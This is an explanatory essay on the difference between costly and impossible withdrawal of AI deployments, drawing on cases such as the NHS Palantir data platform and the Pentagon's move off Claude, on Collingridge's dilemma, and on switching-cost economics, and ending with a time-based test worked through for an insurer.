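# Costly and Impossible Withdrawal of AI Deployments

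## What it means to withdraw an AI deployment

An AI deployment is an AI system in regular use for a particular function of an organisation, such as sorting a hospital's X-rays or watching a bank's payments for fraud. Withdrawing it means ending that use, regardless of who carries on the function afterwards or whether anyone does. Organisations do this because a system works badly or costs too much, a regulator objects, or they have fallen out with the supplier. Sometimes withdrawal is cheap, sometimes it takes a great deal of money and time, and sometimes nobody can do the work any longer without the system. People tend to describe the last two situations in the same words ("we can't take it out now"), although they are quite different.

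England's National Health Service (NHS) is a current example. In 2023 NHS England awarded a £330 million contract for the Federated Data Platform to a consortium led by the American firm Palantir. The platform links hospital datasets and lets hospitals run applications on them for scheduling operations or discharging patients. MPs, doctors and campaigners want the government to use the contract's break clause in February 2027. The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* cites a Financial Times report that ministers have concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive".

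NHS England counted 139 trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) as "live" on the platform in June 2026, but 52 of them did not use any of its applications, according to a health department official's figure that The Week takes from the London Review of Books. Removing the platform would probably disrupt little at those 52. At the other 87, the disruption would depend on what they could still do without it, which usage counts don't measure. The Commons Health and Social Care Committee wants ministers to prepare now so that a replacement could be in place by March 2027, as SoylentNews (2026) reports in a repost from The Register. The committee points to the government's own admission that some trusts already have capabilities beyond the platform's. But it is proposing a change of supplier, which would disrupt hospitals differently from a return to spreadsheets and telephones.

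### Four things that "withdrawal" can mean

The mildest form of withdrawal is replacing one version of a model with another from the same supplier. Suppliers do this routinely. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI platforms offer, notes that OpenAI announces a model's retirement in advance, by email and on a public page, and gives customers time to switch. The change can be so easy that the customer misses it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on financial firms' dependence on AI, points out that a supplier can change the model behind an external interface without notice, so that the service still answers on time and in the right format but its answers get worse.

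In a supplier switch, the organisation withdraws one AI product and replaces it with another. On 27 February 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude after the company refused to lift its restrictions on military use. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quoted the head of a contracting firm who thought that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir, whose Maven platform supplies the military with intelligence analysis and targeting, would have to rebuild parts of its software.

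The deadline passed in late August with Claude still in use. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. If the official is right, the withdrawal took a little over seven months, but other people told the BBC that staff had been using Claude as recently as the week before. The official's statement also doesn't show whether the replacements do the work as well. Still, the switch looks slow and painful rather than impossible.

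Returning the function to people or to simpler software is a different kind of withdrawal. This also happened in part at the Pentagon, where staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Shelby gives a stylised example in which such a return is impossible. A bank replaces its rules engine, a program that flags suspicious payments by fixed rules, with a machine-learning model, and then scraps the engine. Installing next year's version of the model may be routine, but the bank can't go back to the rules because it no longer has them and has kept no other way of monitoring payments without AI.

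Shelby classes this dependency as "irreducible", his term for a component with no viable fallback. This seems too quick, because his scheme also has a "substitutable" class, for components that an alternative model or provider could replace in acceptable time, and nothing in the example rules out buying a rival's fraud model. The bank might be able to change supplier fairly easily but still be unable to do without AI. Which of these facts matters depends on why the bank has to withdraw the system. A rival's product solves the problem if the supplier has gone bankrupt, but not if a regulator has lost confidence in all models of that type.

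Finally, an organisation can give up the function the AI performed. Whether it can do so depends much more on the function than on the AI. Amazon built an experimental recruiting tool that scored job applicants from one to five stars, and ended the project when it could not reliably correct the tool's bias against women. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) retells the case from press reports; according to those reports, a reduced version stayed in limited use into 2018. Recruiters had consulted the scores without relying on them alone, so hiring could continue without them. A hospital, however, could not give up deciding which emergency patient to treat first.

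### Fallbacks, abilities and times

A *fallback* is a way to keep performing the function without AI, in full or at a reduced level. Many organisations have one on paper. Shelby argues that human oversight counts as a fallback only if staff can still work without the AI and practise doing so often enough. Otherwise he calls the fallback "fictional". Ordinary staffing decisions can make it so. The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* reports that in August 2026 Montefiore hospital in the Bronx laid off a dozen nurses who read patient charts, and that the nurses say software replaced them. If the hospital later wanted to remove the software, it might first have to find people to read the charts.

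A *switching cost* is the one-off expense, time and disruption involved in leaving a system when an alternative exists. Examples at the Pentagon include recertification and the loss of the automated agents that its developers had built with Claude. A *missing capability* is an ability that replacing the system requires but that nobody can buy or rebuild in the time available. Whether a capability is missing therefore depends on the deadline. A bank without a rules engine could presumably write a new one in two years, but not in two weeks.

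The NHS contract shows how easily a costly withdrawal can be mistaken for an impossible one. In TechRadar's *Government considers break clause in Palantir's £330 million NHS data contract*, the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley says that the contract leaves the health service with no software at the end and lets the supplier keep all the know-how, which he calls "a permanent lock-in". If he has the terms right, the NHS would have to pay again for whatever it puts in Palantir's place, and this switching cost might be large. But the lock-in would be permanent only if nobody else could supply the functions, and the government's admission about the better-equipped trusts is evidence against that.

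When the missing ability is a human one, the remedy depends on whether people are too few or too unpractised. *Scale dependence* means that people still know how to do the work, but there are too few of them for its present volume. Shelby describes a bank whose AI assistant handles customers' routine queries while a staffed contact centre remains ready to take them over. Each round of job cuts in that centre brings the bank closer to scale dependence, even if the remaining staff are as skilled as before. *Skill dependence* means that the people available can no longer do the work well enough without the system. An organisation can fix scale dependence by adding staff, if it can find them, but fixing skill dependence takes training and someone who still knows enough to give it.

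Frimpong calls the loss of human judgement that AI leaves behind "capability debris" and argues that switching the system off does not restore that judgement. He draws mostly on older research into automation, and there is little direct evidence from withdrawn AI systems. Packer, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology*, surveyed staff two months after an NHS trust withdrew a tool that prioritised chest X-rays. Forty of 187 people replied. Only five of them report on the images, and one of those five said they had grown reliant on the tool. This makes skill dependence in that department plausible but does not show that it existed.

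How much ability an organisation needs depends on its *minimum service*, the lowest level of the function that avoids irreparable harm, which is usually well below normal service. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems, Perez (2026) proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the public a similar minimum during an AI-related interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep the water supply going.

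A recent outage unrelated to AI withdrawal gives an idea of such a floor in practice. On 26 November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions detected a cyber attack and then took some of its services offline. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that regular benefits and pensions went out as normal. People who wanted to make a new claim or report a change in income could do almost nothing online, and by the Monday, four days after the detection, the department had put another 1,400 staff on the telephones, as the Czech portal Volný's *Hackeři s pomocí AI ochromili britské úřady. Vláda neví, kdy obnoví služby* reports. The department kept a reduced service running by taking staff from other work, which piled up in their absence, and a department can only do that for a limited time.

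*Tolerance time* is how long the function can stay below minimum service before the harm is irreparable. It differs even within one department. Officials can backdate a late claim, as this one promised to do, but money that arrives in January does not undo an eviction in December. British financial regulators already ask firms to set a similar limit, called an "impact tolerance", on the disruption to an important service. *Restoration time* is how long it takes to bring a fallback up to minimum service. This may be days for a telephone line with trained staff nearby, but it could be many years for a profession that has stopped training newcomers.

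The *notice period* is the time between the decision to withdraw and the switch-off. The Pentagon had six months and took longer. In the summer of 2026, Israel's health ministry blocked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on state hospital computers without notice, and staff found out when they came to work, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *משרד הבריאות חסם את הגישה לכלי AI בבתי החולים* (2026). The ministry had told hospitals in March to use such tools as little as possible, which gave attentive managers some warning. A long notice period lets an organisation rebuild its fallback while the AI is still running, but without one it has only the tolerance time to do so.

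### Switching off and doing without

Much of the public discussion of stopping AI concerns who has the authority to stop a system and whether the system will actually stop. Even when both are settled, the user may be unable to manage without it. Once its delayed rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require such systems to have a stop button or something similar, and will require an organisation using one to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. But neither existing continuity law nor the AI rules that Perez surveyed require a hospital or a bank to be able to deliver its service without AI, so a hospital could be required to suspend a system without ever having been required to prepare for its absence.

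An outsider can learn just as little from the technical means of withdrawal. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The episode is clear evidence that a supplier can turn off a leading model, but almost no evidence about dependence, because Fable 5 had been public for three days and hardly anyone can have reorganised their work around it. If hospitals had used it for three years, entrenchment (the adjustment of other systems, habits and interests to a technology) would have made withdrawal in 90 minutes far more disruptive.

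*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, lists decision rights and replacement options as separate things that people may retain after delegating work to AI. Switching off access to an AI system also may not end its use. After the Israeli ministry blocked chatbots on its network, hospital staff could still reach them on their own phones.

### Why the wrong label does harm

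If a withdrawal is costly, someone has to estimate the cost, decide who pays it and judge whether removing the system is worth that much. If it is impossible, no amount of money will allow the organisation to withdraw the AI that day. The organisation first has to restore its ability to do the work without the AI, by training people or rebuilding the rules engine, and keep the AI running until the fallback works.

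Treating an impossible withdrawal as merely costly is dangerous because the organisation may switch off the system, find that the fallback listed in its register does not exist, and harm patients or customers. The opposite mistake, treating a costly withdrawal as impossible, attracts less attention because the system stays in place and nothing visible happens. It is also tempting for people who like the system or have built careers around it. Military Times found Pentagon staff who were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude, and a federal agency's chief information officer who planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement. They may well have been right that Claude was the better tool, but that did not make withdrawal impossible, and seven months later the department said it had managed to stop using Claude.

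The phrase reported from the NHS review, "too disruptive", seems to mean that withdrawal would be costly, not impossible. Ministers could support that claim with figures showing which trusts would lose which functions, for how long, and at what expense. The platform's benefits are also uncertain, since Britain's statistics regulator said in July that NHS England lacked sufficient evidence that the platform had directly caused the improvements claimed for it. If some trusts really can no longer schedule operations without it, the government would need to say which ones and restore that ability before it could use any break clause. Delay makes it harder to distinguish costly withdrawal from impossible withdrawal. A government that needs six months to install a replacement can meet a February deadline, at some expense, if it starts in July, but not if it waits until December.

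## Collingridge's dilemma and why late control is expensive

The best-known explanation of why delay makes a technology harder to change is the dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). When NHS England awarded the contract for its data platform in 2023, it could have rejected the platform without disrupting any hospital, but it had no record of how the platform would perform across the health service. By 2026 it had a record, though a disputed one, and hospitals relied on the platform.

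Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find three assumptions in Collingridge's argument, about time, knowledge and power. Roughly, as a technology moves from an early stage to a late one, people learn more about its effects and lose the power to alter it. They add that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This vagueness matters for AI because a system's age is a poor measure of its stage. The bank in Shelby's example reached the late stage as soon as it scrapped its rules engine, no matter how new the fraud model was.

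### What makes a mature technology hard to change

Collingridge's explanation rests mainly on four obstacles: entrenchment, competition, lead time and scale.

Entrenchment is the most familiar reason late control is expensive. As a technology spreads, other technologies, firms and habits adjust to it until each depends on the rest. Liebert and Schmidt compare the result to a train that can only follow its track. The car is the obvious example, and Collingridge drew partly on a history of its development, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review. Kuilman (2025) also uses the car in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, a doctoral thesis on the control of AI systems. Once people could drive a long way in a few hours, they needed fewer villages and inns along the road, and the places where horses and riders used to stop disappeared. Anyone who now wanted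 to travel by horse would have to rebuild them. Kuilman expects AI to entrench itself in the same self-reinforcing way, as institutions write policies around it and users get used to it.

Competition between firms, states or regional blocs narrows the options they seriously consider. Each tries to get further along the same path and doesn't want to spend money exploring a different one. Genus and Stirling give no example of this obstacle, but banking offers one. If every bank has replaced most of its contact centre with an AI assistant, the first to rehire staff takes on a wage bill that its rivals don't have.

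Lead time is the delay between deciding on a change and having it in operation. Nuclear power was Collingridge's main example of a technology with long lead times. Planners who need many years to build a power station have to order it based on a forecast. Collingridge described a trap in energy planning that he called the "hedging circle". To be safe, planners assume generous growth in demand and build large central power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, so the forecast appears to have been right. Energy efficiency and smaller, scattered sources then look like the riskier investment, although nobody has tested them on equal terms.

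Scale was the obstacle for which Collingridge had the most cases: high-rise housing built from prefabricated systems, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. He judged scale by large units, heavy capital spending, dependence on specialised infrastructure and long lead times. Such technologies may be cheap to run per unit of output if the original decision was right, but the same features make a wrong decision slow and expensive to correct. A country with fifty small power stations can close a faulty one and rely on the others, which a country with two enormous stations can't do.

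Collingridge also blamed dogmatism, by which he meant the ways that experts and the organisations paying them shield a favoured technology from criticism. Genus and Stirling mention the scientist who dominated research on environmental lead in the 1930s, and whose findings established an erroneous limit for safe exposure. Dogmatism keeps people from noticing that they should change course, whereas the other obstacles make changing course more expensive.

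### Preferring decisions that are cheap to correct

One might respond to the dilemma by trying to predict harms better, so that the knowledge arrives while change is still easy. Collingridge thought this hopeless. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as an unavoidable part of human decisions, and concluded that people should choose technologies whose mistakes they can find and repair cheaply. Genus and Stirling set out several tests that he applied to a decision:

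- *Control cost* is what it costs to apply a remedy if the decision turns out to be mistaken. Lower is better, and where nobody can estimate it in advance, the option with low fixed costs is preferable because less money is lost on it.
- *Controllability* is wider than the ease of correcting one particular error (his *corrigibility*). It covers how effectively, how cheaply and how soon society can change the direction in which a technology is developing.
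- *Flexibility* depends on how many other options remain open after the decision.
- A decision is *insensitive to error* if people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly, and if having made it leaves them not much worse off than the right choice would have.

Collingridge also wanted people to keep scrutinising technologies after they had become entrenched, and to move in small steps, with the affected groups able to object at each one. He drew on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who had defended this kind of "muddling through" against central planning. A hospital taking this approach would try a triage tool in one department, while others kept using the old procedure, before extending the tool to them.

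The tests are sensible, but they don't settle how much an organisation should pay for the ability to change its mind. Suppose that keeping the old rules engine in working order costs a bank £1 million over the life of the AI contract, and that rebuilding it would cost £9 million. Keeping the engine then has the lower expected cost if the chance of needing it is greater than one in nine. Collingridge would have objected to this calculation, because he thought that such probabilities hide how little anyone knows. Yet a bank that keeps the engine is betting that the chance is not tiny, whether or not it estimates it. His approach is good at directing attention to the £9 million rebuilding cost, which buyers could estimate when they sign the contract but have little reason to look for.

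### Can late control become impossible?

The history of leaded petrol supports the claim that late control is costly and slow, but not that it is impossible. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how the United States settled on leaded petrol in 1925 and how Germany and the United Kingdom eventually phased it out, after refineries and engines had adapted to it for decades. Collingridge evidently thought that people could change entrenched technologies, since he supervised McEvoy (1979), a thesis that compared strategies for removing lead from petrol and offered the results to policy-makers. But the early ignorance he describes can't be the whole explanation for what happened with leaded petrol. Yandell Henderson, a prominent physiologist at Yale, warned at the outset that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease,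 and the industry went ahead anyway.

But drivers could still drive after lead was removed from fuel. Any of the four obstacles could make withdrawal impossible only if it also took away every other way of doing the work.

Competition seems the least likely to make withdrawal impossible. A firm that withdraws an AI system while its rivals keep theirs may lose customers or even close, but the rivals still perform the function. Competition becomes more dangerous when it has pushed every firm in a sector to scrap its fallback, because nobody is then left to learn from or hire.

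Scale usually makes withdrawal expensive but not impossible. If an AI system handles ten times as many enquiries as the staff could, the organisation can hire more people, accept a backlog or restrict the service. Those remedies fail when too few people have the necessary skills and the work can't wait while others train.

Entrenchment can go further because the adjustments may include dismantling the alternative, as with the inns. Even then, the alternative can usually be restored with enough money and patience, but whether that happens soon enough depends on lead time. A two-year wait for a new rules engine only delays withdrawal if the bank has another lawful way to monitor payments in the meantime. Otherwise, withdrawal is impossible until the engine is ready. Withdrawal is therefore most likely to become impossible when entrenchment is combined with a long lead time, and neither would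 be enough alone.

Collingridge's tests can miss how hard an AI deployment is to withdraw. He looked for large, expensive technologies that take years to build. A hospital can install a subscription AI tool in weeks, with little new infrastructure, and can cancel the contract, so the purchase looks flexible by his indicators. But replacing the tool may have a long lead time, because training a radiologist takes years. Anyone applying his tests to an AI deployment therefore has to apply them to both the system and whatever would replace it.

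Collingridge also seems not to have allowed for the loss of human skill. The obstacles that Genus and Stirling collect from his books concern capital, infrastructure, institutions and biased experts, but not the loss of the ability to do the old work. His cases may explain the omission. A government that abandoned nuclear power in the 1970s did not have to teach anyone to run a coal-fired station, because coal-fired stations had been running all along, and there were still bricklayers after tower blocks were built. Entrenchment already covers habits, so it could easily be extended to skills, but the remedy would have to be extended too. Collingridge advised keeping options open. A bank can do that for a rules engine by leaving it on a server and maintaining it, but to keep people's judgement available, it has to keep them practising.

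### The critics

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience since the 1970s has refuted the most extreme form of the dilemma, in which adequate control is never possible. The essay describes three kinds of risk that industrial societies have managed fairly well. The first comes from new technologies that cause harm through familiar mechanisms. A novel engine, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists understand, so regulators don't need to wait for decades of experience with it. The second comes from technologies such as civil aviation and nuclear power, where engineers build precaution into the equipment and the operators' routines from the start. The third comes from scientific research itself, rather than the technologies it later produces.

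Regulation still tends to arrive late. Millions of dirty cars reached the roads before anyone began to clean them up. But it does catch up, even with coal power, which was about as entrenched as a technology can be. According to the essay, tighter controls cut American deaths from respiratory illness caused by coal-fired power stations from an estimated 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010.

The essay's successes are good evidence against fatalism about late control, but weaker evidence about withdrawal. In nearly all of them, including the power stations, society kept the technology and made it safer. That is often the better course, but it doesn't show whether society could have managed without the technology. The clearest example is nuclear power, which Collingridge thought best exhibited his dilemma. The essay answers him with nuclear power's safety record. The only large-scale failure of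 a commercial reactor in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. The essay acknowledges Chernobyl as the exception, with some 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected from cancer. But Collingridge's complaint was also about what a country pays if it decides that building reactors was a mistake, and even a very safe reactor can be ruinously expensive to abandon.

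According to the essay, control can lag and then catch up only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", without sudden collapses or irreversible damage. The same condition applies to AI deployments, where the harm has to stay reparable for as long as the correction takes. The essay also lists three kinds of risk that societies handle badly, two of which resemble those of AI: risks that depend heavily on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, and risks from diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities. Skill dependence belongs to the first kind, because the damage comes from how staff and managers change their behaviour around a system that may be working perfectly.

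Another mechanism in the essay comes from the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who studied natural resources such as fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can bear, and political pressure pushes officials towards optimistic estimates, so boats take too much. An organisation is prone to the same bias when it estimates how well its staff would cope without the AI. It can't be sure, finding out costs money, and assuming they would cope is convenient for everyone involved in the purchase.

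Liebert and Schmidt object that the dilemma places politicians and regulators outside the technology, controlling it much as an operator controls a machine, and assumes that science leads in a straight line to products and then to effects. They think modern research has a practical purpose from the beginning, so people can argue about that purpose long before anyone can list the consequences. This argument applies better to some AI deployments than to others. A hospital knows what it wants a triage tool for when it buys one, but a general chatbot has no such settled purpose, and staff find uses for it that nobody discussed.

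Liebert and Schmidt also make the sharper objection that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously might lead people to stop developing new technologies altogether, because almost anything important will eventually be hard to reverse. This is a fair criticism of the criteria as an absolute rule, but it has less force if they are one consideration among several. For a buyer of AI, meeting them often just means keeping the old procedure usable until the new one has been shown to work. Liebert and Schmidt still keep much of Collingridge's advice, and they want to deal with the dilemma without assuming that anyone can eliminate it.

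Genus and Stirling are more sympathetic. They report the complaint that Collingridge separated technology from society too neatly, and his reply that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Their own criticisms concern politics. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but he never explained how to identify them in advance or how they could prevail against powerful interests. His preference for small steps is also hard to reconcile with problems like climate change, which call for fast and sweeping ones. Genus and Stirling answer that small steps can add up to radical change, but concede that the tension remains. Withdrawing AI involves a similar tension. If a regulator discovers that a model used in every hospital is dangerous, it can't rely on small steps and needs to have prepared in advance.

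In *A forensics of wishing*, Nordmann argues against looking for a solution to the dilemma, because anyone who treats it as a problem to solve has already begun to think of the future as something to design. This objection applies to ambitious schemes for steering technology, but hardly to Collingridge's own advice, which is meant for people who expect the future to surprise them.

The dilemma is also weaker for withdrawal than for harm in general. A hospital may be unable to foresee what an AI system will do wrong in five years, but it can find out this month whether its staff could work without the system by having some of them try. At any stage, an organization willing to pay for such a trial can learn what it needs to know for withdrawal.

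### Does AI spread slowly enough to correct?

If AI takes a long time to spread, people may learn about its harms before they depend on it, which would make the dilemma much milder. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most prominent case for slow change. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They divide technological change into stages, which a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates with law firms. Creating a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on top of it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. The reviewer reads Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that most advances in generative AI so far are invention, with a little innovation, and that diffusion is still distant.

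Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* add that there is a big gap between models and products, and that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. This seems right, and it suggests that test scores don't show how much people depend on a model. For example, a model can improve enormously in a year without any hospital changing how it reads X-rays.

An online reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies, since a slow transformation can still be different in kind. The objection is logically sound, but it does not establish how much time there is for correction, which has to be judged from actual deployments.

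The cases from 2026 are mixed evidence on how quickly organisations come to depend on AI. Many of the NHS trusts counted as "live" on the data platform used none of its applications, which is the gap between having a product and using it that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Yet only three years after the contract was awarded, ministers reportedly thought the platform too disruptive to remove. Pentagon staff had built enough around Claude that removing it took months, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 before many users relied on it. These few conspicuous organisations are weak evidence about the average firm, but they show that diffusion can be slow across an economy and quick inside one department, and the department has to cope when someone switches the system off.

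The speed of adoption may also be the wrong thing to measure. Withdrawal becomes hard when the fallback disappears, which can happen much faster than a technology spreads. Montefiore hospital laid off chart-reading nurses within a single month, and the nurses blame software. Even if a thousand other hospitals took ten years to buy similar software, Montefiore would have no extra time to find people who can read charts. But a hospital that adopted the software overnight and kept its nurses could go back the next morning.

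Slow change is also harder to detect. Henderson predicted in the 1920s that with leaded petrol "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that people would not notice the poisoning as it developed. Skills may fade in the same way, a little each year, with no single event to prompt a manager to check them. Slow diffusion gives an organisation time to correct its course only if somebody is measuring what it can still do without the AI.

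Kuilman suggests reducing entrenchment by limiting how many users a system may have. This would slow its spread through society and keep some people practised in other methods. But a cap on total users would not protect a small hospital whose entire radiology department uses the system. A limit on how much of the old service an organisation may dismantle in the first few years would protect that hospital more directly, but the hospital would have to keep paying for staff and equipment that it bought the AI partly to replace.

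## When a costly withdrawal becomes an impossible one

An organisation can still leave an AI system after dismantling part of its old service. How much it can dismantle depends on what leaving requires. Economists have studied one requirement, money, in detail since the 1980s, and their work explains a good deal about why firms stay with systems they dislike. It covers much less about the people and procedures a firm needs after leaving.

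### What it costs to leave

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) survey research on why customers stay with their suppliers. They trace switching costs to investments that are useful only with one seller, such as equipment, a working relationship, or time spent learning a product. A buyer who switches has to make these investments again. Buyers incur a *transactional* switching cost on every move, such as the effort of returning rented equipment and renting from someone else. A buyer who has learned both products incurs no further *learning* cost when moving between them. A hospital going back to a paper triage procedure might hope that its costs are of this second kind, since its nurses once knew the procedure, but that assumes they haven't forgotten it.

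Switching costs also affect prices. In the survey's simplest model, two identical suppliers compete for one customer over two periods. The service costs either of them *c*₁ to supply in the first period and *c*₂ in the second, and changing supplier costs the customer *s*. In the second period the incumbent can charge just under *c*₂ + *s*, because switching to the rival at a price of *c*₂ would cost the customer slightly more. Both suppliers anticipate this profit and compete for it in the first period, which pushes the first price down to *c*₁ − *s*. If the service costs £1 million a year to supply and switching costs £400,000, the customer pays £600,000 in the first year and £1.4 million in the second. The total is £2 million, the same as it would have paid without switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer warn that markets seldom work this neatly, and think that switching costs on balance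 are more likely to raise prices than to lower them.

In this model the switching cost also protects the customer, because the incumbent would lose the business if it charged more than £1.4 million. Without a rival product or a fallback, the customer loses that protection, and the supplier can charge up to whatever the function is worth to the customer. For a hospital's triage, that could be many times the cost of supplying it. Some of the models Farrell and Klemperer discuss use this higher limit. An organisation with a missing capability may therefore pay a higher price at every contract renewal, even if it never tries to leave.

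Researchers have mostly estimated switching costs from customers' behaviour and market data. Farrell and Klemperer report an estimate for Norwegian bank loans of about 4 per cent of the loan. In a study of American households, changing breakfast cereal had an implicit cost of $3.43, more than the price of any of the cereals. Farrell and Klemperer point out that these studies ignore how today's choice affects later ones. Behaviour is also poor evidence that switching is impossible, because the households acted as if changing cereal were very expensive when they could simply have picked up a different box. A hospital that keeps an AI system year after year may be unable to do without it, or, like the cereal buyers, it may be able to change but reluctant to.

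### Why firms stay after leaving would pay

On a simple view, withdrawing a system is worthwhile when the harm avoided exceeds the switching cost plus the lost benefits, all counted over the same period. Suppose a hospital expects a faulty triage tool to do £3 million of harm over the rest of its contract. If switching costs £1 million and the tool's benefits are worth £1.5 million, the hospital should remove it.

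Firms tend not to leave at that point. Dixit observed in *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) that they stay in business through long periods of operating losses, even when the price of their product has fallen well below its average variable cost. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck base a theory of investment on the facts that firms can't undo most investments and don't know what will happen next. Their theory treats a business decision like a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later. Acting now uses up the option, so a firm may do better to wait for more information.

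In a hypothetical example, an AI system loses a company $1 million a year compared with having people do the work. Removing the system would cost $4 million, and reinstalling it later would cost another $4 million. In a year, the company will learn whether the supplier has fixed the system, with a 50% chance of each outcome. A fixed system would earn the company $1 million a year for the following ten years, while an unfixed one would keep losing $1 million a year.

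If the losses were certain to continue, the company could pay $4 million to leave and save $11 million. But the losses might not continue. If the company leaves today, it pays $4 million, and half the time it then pays another $4 million to come back for a gain of $10 million. Its average result, ignoring interest, is a loss of $1 million. If it waits, it loses $1 million in the first year, then gains $10 million half the time and pays $4 million to leave the other half. Its average result is then a gain of $2 million, so the company is right to keep a system that is currently losing money.

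The company in the example stays because it would have to pay again to return. It ignores its past spending, so it isn't making the familiar mistake of continuing a project because of what it has already cost. The higher the cost of returning, the longer a firm should hesitate to leave. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a theoretical paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that the range of conditions in which a firm neither enters nor leaves a business tends to widen as sunk costs rise. It also finds that well-entrenched firms are more likely to leave when shocks are persistent. A company that thinks its AI supplier is having a bad quarter will therefore wait longer than one that thinks the whole approach has failed.

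The case for waiting depends on being able to leave later at about the same price. In the example, suppose the last people who know the old work retire during the year, so the company can no longer remove the system. If the supplier fails to fix it, the company loses $10 million over the next ten years instead of paying $4 million to get out. The average result of waiting falls from a gain of $2 million to a loss of $1 million, the same as leaving today. Managers who say "let's give it another year" often think of the option to keep the AI and forget that they may lose the option to remove it.

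### Why a missing capability is not just a large cost

Assigning a very large switching cost to a missing capability does not account for the fact that it is missing. Suppose nobody at the hospital can triage patients without the tool, and the switching cost is set at £100 million. Under the rule, the hospital should keep the tool unless it does more than £100 million of harm. If the harm turned out to be £200 million, the hospital should spend the £100 million and switch the tool off tonight, even though it would still have nobody to triage patients in the morning.

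Treating the switching cost as infinite doesn't help either, because the rule would then exclude withdrawal regardless of the harm or the date, even though the hospital might be able to retrain its nurses by June. They can't be ready before then, but the rule doesn't include dates. Before comparing costs and benefits, the hospital needs to know whether it can restore the function in time, because the comparison is useful only for choosing among things it can do.

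### A test based on time

What follows is a synthesis, not an established standard. It compares the time an organisation needs to get its fallback up to minimum service with the time it has before the harm is irreparable. Withdrawal is possible if

restoration time ≤ tolerance time + notice period.

Money matters because an organisation can usually shorten restoration time by paying for overtime, contractors or extra trainers. Withdrawal is *unaffordable* if the organisation could meet the condition only by spending more than it has, and *impossible* if no amount of money would be enough. A loan or gift can make an unaffordable withdrawal possible, but an impossible one needs more time or a smaller task.

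Withdrawal is "possible" here if losing the system's function would not cause irreparable harm. This test covers only the harm from withdrawal, so it doesn't settle whether to withdraw. Anyone with the password can switch off a system that fails the test, and sometimes they should, because the AI is doing worse damage than its absence would. For example, if a hospital's triage tool began sending heart attack patients to the back of the queue, the hospital would be right to turn it off, even though it would cope badly without it.

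The sum on the right-hand side is also valid only if the organisation can rebuild its fallback while the AI is still running. Often it can, because the AI handles the ordinary workload while people train. But trainees need real cases to practise on, and if the AI handles every case, they get none unless managers divert some. If rebuilding can't start until the switch-off, restoration has to fit within the tolerance time alone, however much notice the organisation had.

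### An insurer with forty handlers

Suppose an insurer's AI settles 10,000 claims a day. The insurer still employs 40 human claims handlers, each of whom can settle 50 a day, so without the AI it could settle 2,000. Its minimum service is 6,000 a day, enough to pay the people who would otherwise lose their homes or go without treatment. That takes 120 handlers, 80 more than it has. No trained handlers are for hire at any salary, and training new ones takes 180 days, but the insurer can stay below minimum service for only 30 days.

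If the AI disappears tonight, the insurer has 30 days but needs 180, so sudden withdrawal is impossible even if it has a billion dollars in the bank. Adding 150 days' notice gives the insurer just enough time, and that change alone makes the withdrawal costly instead of impossible. The insurer hires 80 trainees on the day of the decision and pays them $60,000 each, or $4.8 million a year in total.

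The plan has no slack. If training takes 200 days instead of 180, the insurer misses its limit by 20 days. If one trainee in five drops out, it has to start with 100 trainees. In the first month after the switch-off, 40 handlers would settle 2,000 claims a day while 10,000 arrived, leaving 240,000 unsettled by the end of the month. Even with 120 handlers, the backlog would grow by 4,000 a day. Keeping up with new claims would take 200 handlers, 160 more than the insurer has now, at an extra $9.6 million a year. The insurer can pass the test while still far from normal business, because it only has to avoid irreparable harm.

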